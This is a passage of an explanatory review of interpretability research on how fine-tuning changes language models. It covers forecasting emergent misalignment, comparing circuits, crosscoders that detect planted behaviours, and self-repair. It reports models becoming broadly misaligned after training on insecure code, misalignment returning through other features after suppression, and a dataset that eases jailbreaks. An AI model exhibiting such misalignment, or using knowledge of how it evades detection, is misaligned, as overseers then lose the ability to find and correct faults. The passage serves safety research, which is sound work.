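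The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because it compares averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and uses the layer that gave the best result. Li and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning differs from instructing a model to be evil, which should not produce the same pattern. But instruction did produce it in one of their four models, with a correlation of −0.66, compared with −0.65 for fine-tuning. Distance also can't show whether misalignment will appear, only where it would. Betley's secure and insecure datasets used the same prompts, so their distances from any test prompt would be identical, yet only the insecure one caused misalignment.

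Chen, Lee and colleagues ran a much larger test of prediction before training in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), with more than 5,000 questions about whether a given dataset would increase a given fault in a given model. Leading language models did poorly when asked directly, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.65. A forecaster that combined four signals had an AUC of 0.80 on stronger models and new datasets. It relied mostly on a language model's rating of how strongly the data encouraged misbehaviour of any kind. Chen and colleagues took this signal from the persona account.

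An AUC of 0.80 still leaves considerable uncertainty. The forecaster's average squared error was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for giving every case a 22 per cent chance, which is roughly the share of test cases that showed the fault. The test measured faults by multiple-choice answers, which may differ from behaviour in conversation. The forecaster used the data rather than the target model's activations, so its success does not confirm the internal account.

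Forecasts from activations have had mixed results. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over harmless-looking training data, then added this average to the model's activations as it answered questions, before training it on that data. In one model, the method predicted that a preference for pandas would rise from 13 to 26 per cent, and training raised it to 30. It also predicted that a preference for New York would rise from 76 to 83 per cent, but training cut it to 3. They chose the strength of the addition that gave the best result, which nobody could do before training.

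*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) is a better example. It looked for features that distinguish preferred from rejected answers in a dataset before training on it, which led to the finding that Dolci, a common open dataset, makes models easier to *jailbreak*, or trick into ignoring their safety training. But people already knew to worry about jailbreaks. None of these studies predicted a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for, as emergent misalignment was in 2025.

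### Circuits before and after training

Other researchers compare *circuits*, the sets of components and connections that account for how a network does a particular task. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, in which a number mentioned earlier pulls a later estimate towards it. It compares circuits in Llama and Qwen models with those in versions trained to follow instructions, taking the 5 per cent of connections that mattered most in each. The two versions shared 64 to 66 per cent of these connections, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. Within a single model, the circuits for low and high anchors shared 66 to 71 per cent, so training changed the circuit only slightly more than switching between low and high anchors did.

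In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025), fine-tuning added and deleted connections mainly in the middle layers and left the early layers almost unchanged. An explanation of the early layers may therefore stay accurate longer than one of the whole circuit.

Overlap figures are difficult to interpret because researchers calculate them differently. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 65, the overlap is 65 per cent of each circuit but 48 per cent of the 135 distinct connections in the two combined. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports that, by the second measure, circuits for different tasks often overlap by 5 to 15 per cent. But *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found pairs of circuits for the same task in the same network that overlapped by only 4 to 6 per cent. A different circuit found after fine-tuning might therefore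 have existed before it. A better test is to run the old circuit in the new network and check whether it is still faithful.

Biderman and colleagues cite a study that followed circuits through training and across model sizes. The general mechanism stayed the same, but the neurons involved changed considerably. An explanation that names particular neurons is therefore likely to go out of date sooner than one that describes what the neurons do together.

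### Comparing two versions directly

Researchers can also look directly for differences between the two versions, without first explaining each one. A *crosscoder* is a kind of sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models at once. Features that only one model uses may show what training changed. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of its dictionary for such features. In each of ten models that researchers had deliberately trained to show an unusual behaviour, it found a feature that controlled the behaviour. The next best method succeeded on six. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies the approach to separately developed models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

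The ten-out-of-ten result may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning, where nobody has planted one particular behaviour to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) shows that results depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. Generating the training data by another procedure made the behaviour harder to detect inside the models and changed which training methods left the clearest traces. Results also depended on which earlier version of the model researchers used for comparison.

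A change in activations may also be largely unrelated to the behaviour being studied. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), activations drifted back and forth throughout training whether models were becoming more or less aligned. The misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

### When other parts compensate

Ablation, the usual test of whether a component matters, can understate the component's importance even when the weights stay fixed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled one attention layer at a time in a language model and found that another layer often partly compensated, which researchers call *self-repair*.

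Suppose the main component adds 1.0 to the score of the right answer and a backup adds 0.1. If researchers remove the main component, the backup's contribution rises to 0.7, so the score falls by only 0.4. Removing the backup alone lowers the score by 0.1. Adding these two drops gives an estimate of 0.5 for the pair's combined contribution, but removing both lowers the score by 1.1.

The best-studied case is how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Three attention heads copy "Mary" to the answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two ways other heads compensate when researchers disable these three. Backup heads attend more to the name and copy it, and heads that normally suppress copying attend less to the name and so suppress it less.

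*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups by removing the main heads and then measuring the contributions of the others. One backup's contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21, while that of a randomly chosen head stayed near zero. Before the removal, the backup already directed 29 per cent of its attention to the right name, so attention patterns can help identify backups without removing anything. But researchers already knew which heads were backups in this circuit, so the method was easier to check than it would be elsewhere.

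Self-repair also occurs outside that task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed individual attention heads from several models running on ordinary text and found self-repair in many of the later layers, though the amount varied between heads.

Something similar can happen during training. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained their model for much longer, misalignment returned even though they were still penalising the same features. Their evidence suggests it returned through other features or layers. They had correctly identified features that caused misalignment in a short training run, but the list was incomplete for a long one.

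### The case for studying training

Biderman and colleagues argued in June 2026 that a science of AI must explain how training produces a network's behaviour, rather than only describe the finished network. They criticised developers for trying to "fix it in post", a film-making phrase for correcting mistakes after shooting. When the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but did not remove the bias in the network.

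Researchers have set three goals, each harder than the last: predicting a property before training ends, intervening during training to change the outcome, and designing training that reliably produces the property. Some work already moves towards these goals. Researchers found that neurons that respond to a single class of input, which once seemed a promising way to explain networks, harm performance and are left over from early training. Researchers have also changed when a language model develops an internal representation of syntax, and confirmed that its grammatical abilities depend on that representation. *Patterning* (2026) reports an early step towards design, in which reweighting the training data changed a network's internal structures as predicted.

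The hardest objection to answer is that models must be made safe before such a theory exists, and that fixes after training often work. The OpenAI team reduced GPT-4o's emergent misalignment to 0.1 per cent with only 120 examples of secure code. Biderman and colleagues accept that quick fixes are often necessary, but blame this approach for many recurring failures. Suppressed misalignment can also return. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a method that cut it from about 20 to 3 per cent by changing the training prompts, but other prompts could bring much of it back.

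Predicting faults may not require a theory of training. Chen and colleagues forecast them from the data and past results. Once the forecasts improve, that may be enough for a developer who only wants to avoid known faults. Biderman and colleagues reply that a predictor that explains nothing is just another success that nobody understands. Their point matters most when a new training method is unlike any in the record, because past results are then a poor guide.

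Researchers also need access to the training process to study it. Schreiber and Goldstein could examine checkpoints of the open models but not of GPT-4o, so they could not tell when its misalignment began. They could only lower its learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Lowering it removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the performance on the coding task.
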